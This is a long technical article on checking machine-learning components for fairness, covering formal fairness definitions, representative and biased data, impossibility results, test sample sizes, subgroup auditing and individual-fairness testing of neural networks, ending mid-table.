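# Verifying fairness in machine-learning components, and the role of representative training data

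## What it means to check a learned component for fairness

In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. The resulting function is usually built into a larger product as a learned component. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system, the classifier that marks suspicious chest X-rays for a radiologist, and the scoring model in a bank's loan software. A learned component's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The component is fair if it does not treat people differently, or perform worse for them, because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, age or skin tone that should affect neither treatment nor performance.

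Attempts to quantify fairness are older than machine learning. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace them to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers tried to define what would make a university entrance test or a hiring procedure fair. Those researchers proposed many definitions, noticed that some could not be satisfied at the same time, and never agreed on one. Many of today's definitions descend from these early ones.

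Verification means checking a component against a written requirement. Engineers write conventional software to meet requirements set in advance. A learned component has training examples in place of a full specification, because nobody has written down, for example, what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Engineers can still write requirements for particular aspects of its behaviour, including fairness.

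A survey of the field, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), separates auditing from strict verification. Auditing is a search for a counterexample, such as a pair of inputs on which the component breaks the fairness requirement. Strict verification is a proof that no counterexample exists within a stated domain. One counterexample shows that a component fails, but even a long search that finds none does not show that it passes. Showing that requires a fairness certificate, which is a proof, or a statistical bound with stated confidence, that the component meets a given definition of fairness under given assumptions.

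### Why fairness is hard to write as a requirement

A requirement for a brake can name a stopping distance. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, give the contrasting example of a loan system whose applicants must be "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". No engineer can test that. Fair treatment might refer to approval rates, to false positives or to something else. "Financial background" might take in income, job history or home address, some of which give away a person's ethnicity or sex, and the sentence leaves out lending law altogether. A usable requirement, on their account, has to settle four matters:

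- which people it protects;
- which characteristics must not distinguish between them in this context;
- which attributes the system may justifiably use even where the result is unequal (a licensing authority may turn blind applicants away from a driving test);
- which notion of fairness applies.

The choice of fairness notion has caused public disputes. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, violated equality of error rates. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that the tool was fair because it satisfied two other measures, equal accuracy and predictive parity. No written requirement specified which measures the tool had to satisfy.

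It can also be unclear which part of a system the requirement should apply to. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank with two components. The first lawfully uses nationality and place of birth to score the risk of money laundering. The second sets credit limits based partly on that score. Nationality therefore influences the credit limit even though the second component never receives it, and an engineer who examined only that component's list of inputs would find nothing wrong.

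### The definitions

Let Ŷ denote the component's output, Y the truth, and G the group a person belongs to. Ŷ = 1 is the positive output (an approval, or a flag that a pedestrian or a disease is present). Each group fairness definition requires a particular rate to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups.

Demographic parity requires each group to receive the positive output at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

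In practice, checkers allow some disparity between groups. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) takes its tolerance from the "80% rule", a US hiring guideline under which minority candidates should get offers at a rate at least 80% of the majority's.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. It permits a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as the percentages match, and this can come about quite naturally when one group has little training data. And where the groups really do differ in how often Y = 1, even a perfectly accurate component violates it. Their alternative looks only at people who share the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates:

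Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The miss rate, the share of true cases that the component fails to detect, is one minus the true-positive rate, so a gap between groups is the same size in both rates. Equalized odds is stricter because it requires equal false-positive rates, measured among people with Y = 0, as well as equal true-positive rates.

Predictive parity swaps the two sides of the condition, so that a positive output is equally trustworthy in every group:

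Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

This quantity, the share of flagged people who are true cases, also goes by the name of precision.

Worst-group performance drops the comparison and reports how well the component serves the group it serves worst. With the true-positive rate as the measure, that is

min over g of Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)

Minimising the expected loss of the worst-off group is a simple case of a more general idea in robust optimisation, where the designer minimises the largest expected loss over a set of possible populations. In this case, the set contains one population per group.

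Individual fairness compares people, not groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a distance d(x, y) that says how alike two individuals are for the task at hand. The component M, which may be partly random, maps each individual to a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if for every pair

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between distributions. People who are nearly alike must get nearly the same odds. The weak spot is d itself. Dwork and colleagues count justifying access to such a metric among the hardest parts of their framework, and they suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation propose one.

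Verification work mostly uses a narrower version that avoids the problem. For Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, a model M is individually fair if the input domain contains no pair x, x′ such that

- x and x′ agree on every attribute that is not protected,
- they differ on at least one protected attribute, and
- M(x) ≠ M(x′).

A stronger variant requires the same output even when the other attributes also differ slightly, for instance by five years of age. Counterfactual fairness, a related definition, requires that the output for a person would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership causes changed as well. Checking it therefore takes a causal model of how the attributes influence one another.

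### One component, several verdicts

Suppose that a screening component examines 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Definition that compares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | |
| True cases | 90 | 20 | |
| True cases found | 81 | 14 | |
| False alarms | 81 | 8 | |
| Flagged share | 0.18 | 0.22 | Demographic parity |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
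| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | Equalized odds |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.64 | Predictive parity |

None of the definitions holds exactly here, so we apply the 80% tolerance, which requires the smaller rate to be at least 80% of the larger. The ratio of flagged shares is 0.82, so the component passes demographic parity. The ratio of true-positive rates is 0.78, so it fails equal opportunity and therefore equalized odds, although the false-positive rates are identical. The ratio of precisions is 0.79, so it narrowly fails predictive parity, but this time group B has the better figure.

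The component that misses three in ten cases in group B passes the demographic parity check, but a perfect component would fail it. A perfect component would flag only the true cases, which make up 10% of group A and 20% of group B, giving a ratio of 0.5.

The component finds 86% of true cases across all 1,000 people, but its worst-group performance is 70%. An engineer could satisfy equal opportunity by making the component miss more people in group A until both rates were 70%. This would not help anyone in group B or improve worst-group performance, which is one reason the choice of measure matters for safety functions. An engineer also cannot require every definition at once, because some of the definitions generally exclude each other when true cases are more common in one group than in another.

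### A function alone, or a function with a population

The table contains no information about individual fairness. Checking that requires running the component on matched pairs of inputs and comparing the outputs, or proving something about all such pairs. Individual fairness depends only on the function, while group fairness also depends on the population.

An example that Bastani and colleagues adapted from earlier work shows how the result of a group fairness check depends on the population model, which is the probability distribution over people that the verifier assumes. The program offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years of experience. In the population model, half the candidates are men, and college rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10. Experience is also normally distributed, with a mean of 15 years for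 men and 10 for women, and a standard deviation of 5 for each. Under these assumptions, about 98% of men and 84% of women get an offer. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.86, so the program passes the 80% rule. If the women who apply instead average seven years of experience, about 66% of them get an offer, the ratio falls to 0.68, and the same program fails.

The program satisfies the matched-pair version of individual fairness whoever applies. It never reads a candidate's sex, so two candidates who differ only in sex always get the same answer. A mortgage program, too, may be fair for one set of applicants and unfair for another, as Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness as a Program Property*.

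Individual fairness is a worst-case property, as *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) puts it, while group fairness is an average-case one. If a model treats just one pair of similar people differently, it violates individual fairness, even if no such people will ever apply. A group measure can look perfect even when many individuals would get a different answer with a different protected attribute, as long as the harm falls equally on both groups.

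Individual fairness can be checked from the function alone, with two qualifications. First, the verifier still has to specify which inputs count. Biswas and Rajan, for example, let weekly working hours range from 1 to 100 when they check models that predict income. This range sets which values are possible, not how common they are. Second, some versions of individual fairness do depend on frequencies. Albarghouthi and colleagues define it as a bound on the probability that two similar people get different outputs, and computing that probability requires a population.

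Dwork and colleagues prove that their individual condition guarantees demographic parity between two groups if and only if the groups are close together under the similarity metric. They measure closeness by the Earthmover distance, which is roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. So whether treating similar people similarly produces equal rates depends on how different the groups are to begin with.

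The data a checker needs depends on the definition of fairness. Biswas and Rajan verify matched pairs without training data or correct labels, because the question concerns only the function. Hardt and colleagues point out that a group measure, by contrast, depends only on the joint distribution of output, group and true outcome. To get that distribution, the checker must either assume a population model or collect a test set to stand in for the population. Both options raise the question of whether the model or test set is representative.

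### Representative data

The word "representative" has never had a single meaning. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace it to the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed replacing full censuses with samples that would be an "approximate miniature" of the country. By 1934 Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern sampling theory, was applying the word to the sampling method instead of the sample, so a sample with deliberately lopsided proportions could still come from a representative procedure.

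Data can be representative in two senses that matter for fairness. The first is proportional representativeness, which means that groups appear in the data in the same shares as in the population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) applies this sense to training, validation and test data. It adds the caveat that nobody can demonstrate that a sample matches the population's distribution if that distribution is unknown. The second sense is coverage, which means that every relevant group or condition appears often enough, whatever its share of the population.

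A dataset can match the population and still contain few examples of a small group. In *Representation Bias in Data*, Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 60, where pregnant people make up 5% of the target population. A random sample that reproduces the 5% still gives the component few examples to learn from. Coverage instead requires a minimum number of records from each group. In their example of 1,000 records and a threshold of 100, the data cover men and women if there are at least 100 records for each sex. They also describe a more demanding measure, which compares group sizes with each other. At a ratio of 0.8, the same dataset would need at least 445 women. This measure requires groups of nearly equal size, which is a different goal from matching the population or reaching a minimum count.

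Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, give a measure for each sense of representativeness. They measure proportional representativeness by a distance between the sample's distribution and the population's. Coverage can be measured by Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the data in group i. With natural logarithms, a dataset split 900 to 100 scores 0.33 and one split 500 to 500 scores 0.69. If the population is split nine to one, the first dataset matches its proportions better but has less than half the entropy of the second.

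They also examined how the word is used in 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 61% used it in the coverage sense and 14% in the miniature sense, with some papers using several senses. Ten only asserted that their data were representative. A requirement for "representative data" that does not specify the sense is about as hard to test as the loan requirement above.

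Coverage also depends on which people are counted. In the worked table, group B has 100 people and would meet a threshold of 100. But its miss rate is calculated from only the 20 who are true cases, the low end of the 20 to 50 samples that Shahbazi and colleagues cite as a minimum for a minority subpopulation.

Faults in training data and test data have different effects. Training data shape the component, so it may work less well for a group that is scarce in them. Test data do not change the component, but they determine what the checker believes about it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses "representation bias" for a development sample that leaves people out and "evaluation bias" for a flawed benchmark or measure. In experiments for *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) remove up to 100% of a disadvantaged group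 from the training data but keep the group in the test data, because otherwise the tests would not show the damage.

A test set does not need population shares to measure a group's rates correctly. If group B in the table had 500 people instead of 100, with the same mix of cases, its true-positive rate would still be 0.70. Only the overall share of true cases found would change, from 86% to 79%. Testers can therefore include extra people from a small group, but they cannot freely change the mix of cases within it. Suppose they recruit group B as half true cases and half not, as medical studies often do to save effort. The true-positive and false-positive rates stay at 0.70 and 0.10, but the flagged share rises from 0.22 to 0.40 and precision from 0.64 to 0.88. Testers can still check equal opportunity with this sample, but they must reweight the results to check demographic parity or predictive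 parity. Even the true-positive rate will be wrong if the recruited cases are easier than the group's usual ones.

### Label bias and proxies

Every definition that involves Y assumes that the true outcome is known, but a dataset contains only recorded outcomes. Label bias occurs when those records are systematically wrong against one group. Ceccon and colleagues measure it as the share of a disadvantaged group's positive cases that are recorded as negative. One source is underdiagnosis, since a sick patient with poor access to care can be recorded as healthy. Another is the use of a convenient proxy for the quantity of interest. Ramadan and colleagues describe an algorithm that many US hospitals used to decide who needed extra care. It used health costs to measure medical need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with equally sick white patients.

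A component trained on biased labels learns their errors, and biased labels in the test data make the fairness check unreliable. In the earlier example, the component finds 14 of 20 true cases in group B. If doctors never diagnosed four of the six people it missed, the test set lists only 16 cases, the measured true-positive rate is 14 out of 16, or 0.88, and the gap to group A shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.03. The component then passes equal opportunity at the 80% tolerance. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes the same problem in hiring, where a company trains on performance reviews as a substitute for the quality of an employee's work and then tests fairness on held-out reviews with the same bias.

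*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measured the effect on components that outline objects in images by deliberately corrupting labels and keeping clean copies. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but increased it from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the clean ones. Clean copies are usually unavailable outside an experiment, so a checker who sees a gap narrow has reason to question the labels before concluding that the component has become fairer.

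A proxy is an input from which a protected attribute can be inferred. Caton and Haas list postcode as a possible proxy for race, and occupation and working hours as possible proxies for gender. In 2016 Amazon's software for planning free delivery left out some neighbourhoods with African American communities in the United States, although it did not explicitly use customers' ethnicity. Proxies often work in combination, which makes them hard to spot by checking inputs one at a time. Ceccon and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs, and measure the strength of the proxies by its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

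Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs does little to make a component fair when proxies remain. A component that never receives a person's race will still always pass the matched-pair version of individual fairness, because changing only the race cannot change its output. For example, a lender that sorted applicants by postcode alone could hold a valid certificate of individual fairness with respect to race and still turn down most applicants of one race.

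## What mathematics says about fairness claims and sample size

Fairness claims have two mathematical limits that better engineering cannot remove. Some definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at the same time, and verifying some claims requires far more test data than a typical test set contains.

### Why precision and error rates conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links a group's base rate p (the share of its members who are true cases) to its true-positive rate (TPR), false-positive rate (FPR) and precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV).

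Take a group of N people. It has pN true cases, and the component finds TPR × pN of them. It also has (1 − p)N other people, and the component raises false alarms on FPR × (1 − p)N of those. By the definition of precision, the ratio of false alarms to true finds is

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and solving for the false-positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Both groups in the table above satisfy this identity. For group A, it gives 1/9 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.10. For group B, the component raised 8 false alarms and found 14 true cases, so the identity gives 1/4 × 8/14 × 0.70 = 0.10.

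Now suppose an engineer wants both groups to have a precision of 0.5 and a true-positive rate of 0.9. The base rates are still 0.1 and 0.2, so the false-positive rates have to be 0.10 in group A and 1/4 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.225 in group B. The engineer can match any two of group A's three rates in group B, but never all three:

| Rates matched to group A | True cases found in B (of 20) | False alarms in B (of 80) | TPR | FPR | Precision |
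|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and TPR | 18 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| Precision and FPR | 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| TPR and FPR | 18 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

For a safety function, the second row is the worst because the component misses 12 of the 20 people it should find. In the third row, the only remaining inequality is that alarms are more often correct for group B. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, prioritizes the missed-case rate at a fixed alarm rate for sepsis warnings. In septic shock, each hour's delay in effective treatment lowers survival by about 7.6% on average.

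The identity also explains how ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS. In the data ProPublica published, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds p/(1 − p) are 1.04 and 0.64. With equal precision and equal true-positive rates, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also had a higher true-positive rate for Black defendants, which raises the ratio, and ProPublica found a ratio of nearly two. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at both cut-offs.

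The p in the equation comes from recorded outcomes, so label bias can create the conflict in the recorded data even when the true base rates are equal.

### The same conflict for scores

Many components output a probability and leave the yes-or-no decision to a later step. For these, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

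- calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive the score v, a share v are true cases;
- balance for the positive class: true cases have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class: everyone else also has the same average score in both groups.

A few lines of algebra show why these collide. Let x be the average score of true cases and y the average score of everyone else. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so

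p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x + y) = y

must hold for both groups. If the base rates differ, it can do so only when y = 0 and x = 1. Every true case then scores 1 and everybody else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

The conflict therefore vanishes in two situations, when prediction is perfect and when the base rates are equal. The theorem applies to any scores, including those produced by human judgement. For yes-or-no outputs, Chouldechova's identity shows that the conflict also vanishes when a component never raises a false alarm, because its precision is then 1 and its false-positive rate 0 in every group, whatever the base rates. Neither result rules out requiring equal opportunity together with predictive parity, as in the first row of the table, so long as the false-positive rates may differ.

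Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, the data must be close to one of the two special cases. How much the groups can still differ depends on the tolerance. Suppose the component finds 15 of the 20 true cases in group B and raises 10 false alarms. Its true positive rate is then 0.75 in group B and 0.90 in group A, its false positive rate is 0.125 and 0.10, and its precision is 0.60 and 0.50. In each pair, the smaller value is at least 80% of the larger, so the component passes equalized odds and predictive parity at the 80% tolerance, yet it misses 25% of true cases in group B and 10% in group A. For a safety requirement, it is better to limit the miss rate directly.

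Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group with base rate p has a flagged share of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so if two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their flagged shares differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only if the base rates match or the component flags true cases and other cases at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes the same choice between equal base rates and random selection.

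*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can settle whether a component is fair. Each criterion compares the average of some function across two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, there is always another function whose averages differ, even when every listed criterion holds exactly and the base rates are equal. Under the theorem, every such difference counts as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would object to. The theorem is a good reason to distrust an unqualified claim that a component "is fair", but it does not undermine a requirement that specifies its measure and groups.

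### Where a gap comes from

Whether more data will fix a gap in the chosen fairness measure depends on the source of the gap. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits the gap into three parts.

Imagine training the same algorithm many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For any given person, the majority vote of the resulting components is the main prediction. The optimal prediction is the best that anyone could do from the available inputs. Then:

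- noise is the error that remains in the optimal prediction, because the inputs do not settle the outcome;
- bias is the error from the main prediction differing from the optimal one;
- variance is the error from individual components departing from the main prediction, because each saw a different sample.

(For error rates, a departure counts as a reduction in error where the majority vote is wrong.) The expected error of group a is the sum N_a + B_a + V_a, and the gap between two groups is

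|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

More training data from the same source reduces variance, usually most for groups with few examples. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires new kinds of input. If a camera image at dusk holds too little information to tell a child from the background, a million more such images will not help, though another kind of sensor might. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can, in expectation, close the gap in error between them without extra information or a departure from the best possible predictions.

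They describe the effect of sample size with a learning curve for each group,

error_a(n_a) = α_a × n_a^(−β_a) + δ_a

where n_a is the number of training examples from group a. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, and δ_a, which consists of noise and any lasting bias, stays. (A later scaling law for group allocations has a similar form.)

In an experiment on predicting high incomes from US census data, the gap in miss rate between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. The fitted curves suggest that, even with unlimited data, gaps of about 0.04 in the miss rate and 0.08 in the false-positive rate would remain. Among managers and executives, the component missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspect that the available inputs explain men's salaries better in those jobs, in which case finer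 job categories would help more than additional records.

In a study by Chen and colleagues, a group's share of the data was a poor guide to the model's error on that group. The model predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. It did best on Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, rather than on white patients, who made up 70.8%. Its error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, although the two groups had similar death rates, at 10.9% and 10.3%.

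The decomposition is hard to measure. Three methods of estimating the noise for men in the census data gave upper bounds of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.29. The analysis also assumes the recorded labels are correct. The three differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Extra data may therefore widen a gap if a difference in variance had been offsetting an opposite difference in noise.

Groups can also differ in how much data they need. Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, ranked four groups in the same census data by how many examples a linear model would need to be approximately fair. Black men would need the most, but the dataset includes only 2,616 of them, compared with 19,174 white men. The method ranks the groups but doesn't estimate how many examples each one needs. Still, the ranking suggests that neither population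 shares nor equal shares are automatically the right target for training data.

### How many people a test needs

Test data only need to measure a rate precisely enough to support a claim. If the true rate is r and the test set contains n independent true cases, the standard error of the measured true-positive rate is √(r(1 − r)/n), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Roy and colleagues stress that the number of true cases in the smaller group limits a comparison between groups.

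In the two-group table, group B's true-positive rate of 0.70 is based on 20 true cases. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21/20), or about ±0.20, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. Group A's rate of 0.90 is based on 90 true cases and has a margin of ±0.06. The gap between the groups is 0.20 with a margin of ±0.21, so its interval just includes zero. But Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a probability of about 3% for a result at least this uneven if the rates were equal. The data hint at a real gap but provide very little information about its size.

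To shrink the margin for group B to ±0.05, a tester needs

n = r(1 − r) / SE² = 0.21 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 323 true cases

where SE is the standard error. The formula is the ordinary one for estimating any rate, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) applies it to checks on online platforms. Since one in five people in group B is a true case, 323 cases means recruiting about 1,615 people from the group. If group B is 10% of the population and the tester draws people at random, the test set has to contain about 16,150 people.

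A proportionally representative sample can still include too few people from a group to verify a claim about that group. The original 1,000 people match the population's shares exactly but cannot support a claim about group B. Clinical data show the same problem. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* examines a model for acute kidney injury, for which the recommended minimum is 511 patients. A random sample of that size would contain about 370 white, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

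The remedy is to sample by group. At a rate of 0.90, group A needs about 139 true cases for a margin of ±0.05, or 1,390 people. The two groups together then need about 3,000 people instead of 16,150. The margin for the gap between them is wider, about ±0.07, because both rates contribute error. Anyone who needs only miss rates could reduce the sample further by recruiting only true cases, if those recruited are typical of the group's true cases.

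The best way to divide a fixed number of samples among groups depends on what is being estimated. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) compares random sampling with giving each group an equal number of queries, and notes that the equal split may not be the best one. For an overall rate, the most efficient allocation is proportional to each group's size times its standard deviation, so most samples go to the majority group. For a gap between two groups, it is proportional to the standard deviation alone. If the true-positive rate is 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B, about 40% of the sampled positive cases should come from group A and 60% from group B.

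Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates where this "no-power" zone begins for demographic parity. If 90% of the population is rejected, a test at the 5% level cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. As a rough check, the chance that 35 people in a row are rejected at the ordinary rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the cut-off for one side of a two-sided test.

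The method uses a standard large-sample test when every relevant count is at least 30 and a Bayesian calculation otherwise, and it reports a violation only if chance is an unlikely explanation. This protects developers from false accusations based on data from a handful of people, but it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side for verification, because a group with hardly any data will nearly always pass. A certificate should instead require the whole confidence interval to lie within the allowed range, so that a small sample fails until somebody collects more data.

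The chance of detecting a gap also depends on the test. In simulations with 500 people, *FairTree* (2026) reports that one kind of test still had a high chance of detecting a gap when the minority was 20% of the sample, while another had a low chance at every minority share. Roy and colleagues built synthetic data for 16 diseases and 15 ways of grouping patients, including income and insurance. How often a grouping showed a significant disparity correlated moderately with the size of its gap (0.56) and more strongly with the gap divided by the smallest gap the sample could detect (0.78). An audit that finds no significant disparity may therefore have had too few patients to detect one.

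### Overlapping groups

The discussion so far has put each person in one of two groups. Real people have a sex, an age and a skin tone at once, and a component can look fair on each attribute separately while being grossly unfair to people with a particular combination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that, in a population split evenly by sex and by race, gives the positive output only to Black men and white women. Men and women each receive it half the time, as do Black and white people, but Black women never receive it.

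This also happens in practice. In a follow-up on four datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained models to have equal false-positive rates on each protected attribute separately. On three of the four datasets, substantial gaps remained in subgroups defined by several attributes together. They measured these gaps on the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on new people.

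The number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. At 1,615 people per group, testing every group to within ±0.05 would require about 1.65 million people, even with perfect sampling by group. Some groups may also be missing from the data. Balashankar and Lees found no single women in a widely used German credit dataset of 1,000 people.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about 50 of the 1,024 groups would show a statistically significant gap even if the component were perfectly fair. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the tester has to widen each margin from 1.96 to about 4.06 standard errors, which raises the requirement from 323 true cases per group to roughly 1,400.

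Kearns and colleagues offer what looks like a much cheaper bargain. They show that on the order of d/ε² people are enough to estimate the rates of all 2^d groups to within an error ε, so the data requirement grows with the number of attributes d and not with the number of groups. The catch is in what they measure. They multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population and require the product to stay below a limit γ:

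share of population × gap ≤ γ

For false-positive rates, the share counts only the group's members who are not true cases. A gap of 5 percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of the population scores 0.005, the same as a gap of 50 points in a group that makes up 1%. Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting as statistically necessary, since nobody can estimate rates for vanishingly small groups. Ferrara and colleagues quote the objection that it may leave small subgroups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly. Both points are correct, but the objection matters more for a safety function, because a very high miss rate is no less dangerous when it affects only 1% of pedestrians.

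### Searching for the worst-treated group

With enough attributes, even checking every group becomes computationally difficult. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to the known problem of learning to predict the component's outputs from protected attributes alone. If some rule such as "women over 60" predicts the outputs better than guessing, the rule or its opposite picks out a group that the component treats differently.

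That learning problem is hard in the worst case. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) shows this for halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a threshold. Even when a simple combination of attributes fits almost all the examples, finding a halfspace that does slightly better than chance is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), such NP-hardness results cover only algorithms that must return a halfspace, and results for other algorithms rest on further assumptions. The NP-hardness results therefore apply to an auditor who has to name the offending group as a halfspace. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that auditing halfspace groups stays hard even when the attributes follow a normal distribution,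 assuming that a lattice problem called learning with errors is hard. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) describes this barrier as surprisingly strong.

Worst-case hardness does not rule out methods that usually work. Kearns and colleagues search for unfairly treated subgroups with ordinary linear regression. Any search for counterexamples can miss a worse case, so theirs gives only a lower bound on unfairness. They therefore compared it with an exhaustive check on data about 1,994 US communities, using two racial attributes and 400 subgroups. At the start, the weighted gap exceeded 0.02 in 61% of the subgroups. After about 1,300 rounds of retraining against the groups the search found, the largest gap in the exhaustive check was under 0.0028. The search had missed nothing important, though two attributes make an easy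 case.

For most safety functions, the amount of data will limit fairness testing before computing time does. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin tones make 48 combinations. A computer can list these instantly, but including 1,615 people for each would require a test set of about 77,500 people.

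## Testing and proving that matched individuals are treated alike

Tests of group fairness need data on thousands of real people, but a tester can check matched pairs with made-up inputs. The tester takes one input, changes the protected attribute, runs the component on both versions and compares the outputs. If they differ, the pair is a counterexample.

A network with a single hidden neuron is enough to show how the methods work. It receives a score x between 0 and 1 and a protected attribute a, which is 0 or 1, and computes

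h = ReLU(x + 0.2a − 0.5)

y = h − 0.1

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and a neuron whose output is 0 is inactive. The network approves an applicant if y is positive, so it approves people with a = 0 when x is above 0.6 and people with a = 1 when x is above 0.4. At x = 0.5, y is −0.1 for a = 0 and 0.1 for a = 1, so two otherwise identical applicants get different decisions. Decisions differ this way for any score between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the range.

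### Generating test inputs

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) describes several tools that search for such pairs. Themis draws inputs at random and computes a fairness score from the results. On the small network, about one random input in five would reveal a violation. Aequitas searches first across the whole domain and then close to the violations it has found. If it finds a violation at x = 0.5, trying 0.48 and 0.53 is much more likely to reveal another than drawing new scores at random.

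ADF and EIDIG use the network's gradient, which shows how a small change in each input would change the output, to search for inputs where changing the protected attribute is likely to change the answer. EIDIG is faster because it carries momentum over from earlier steps and calculates the gradient less often. Both can get stuck. On the small network, for example, a search starting at x = 0.2 has no gradient to follow because the neuron is inactive there for both values of a. NeuronFair is designed to avoid this problem by using the activity of neurons inside the network to guide the search.

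Violations are common in ordinary networks. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) measured them in networks trained on four standard datasets: Adult (US census records, used to predict high income), Compas (reoffending), German Credit (credit risk) and Bank Marketing (whether a client will take out a term deposit). They tried other values of the protected attribute on every record, then on 100,000 inputs drawn at random from all possible attribute combinations.

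| Dataset and protected attribute | Real records whose output changes | Random inputs whose output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Compas, age | 44.86% | 10.94% |
| Adult, age | 21.64% | 3.65% |
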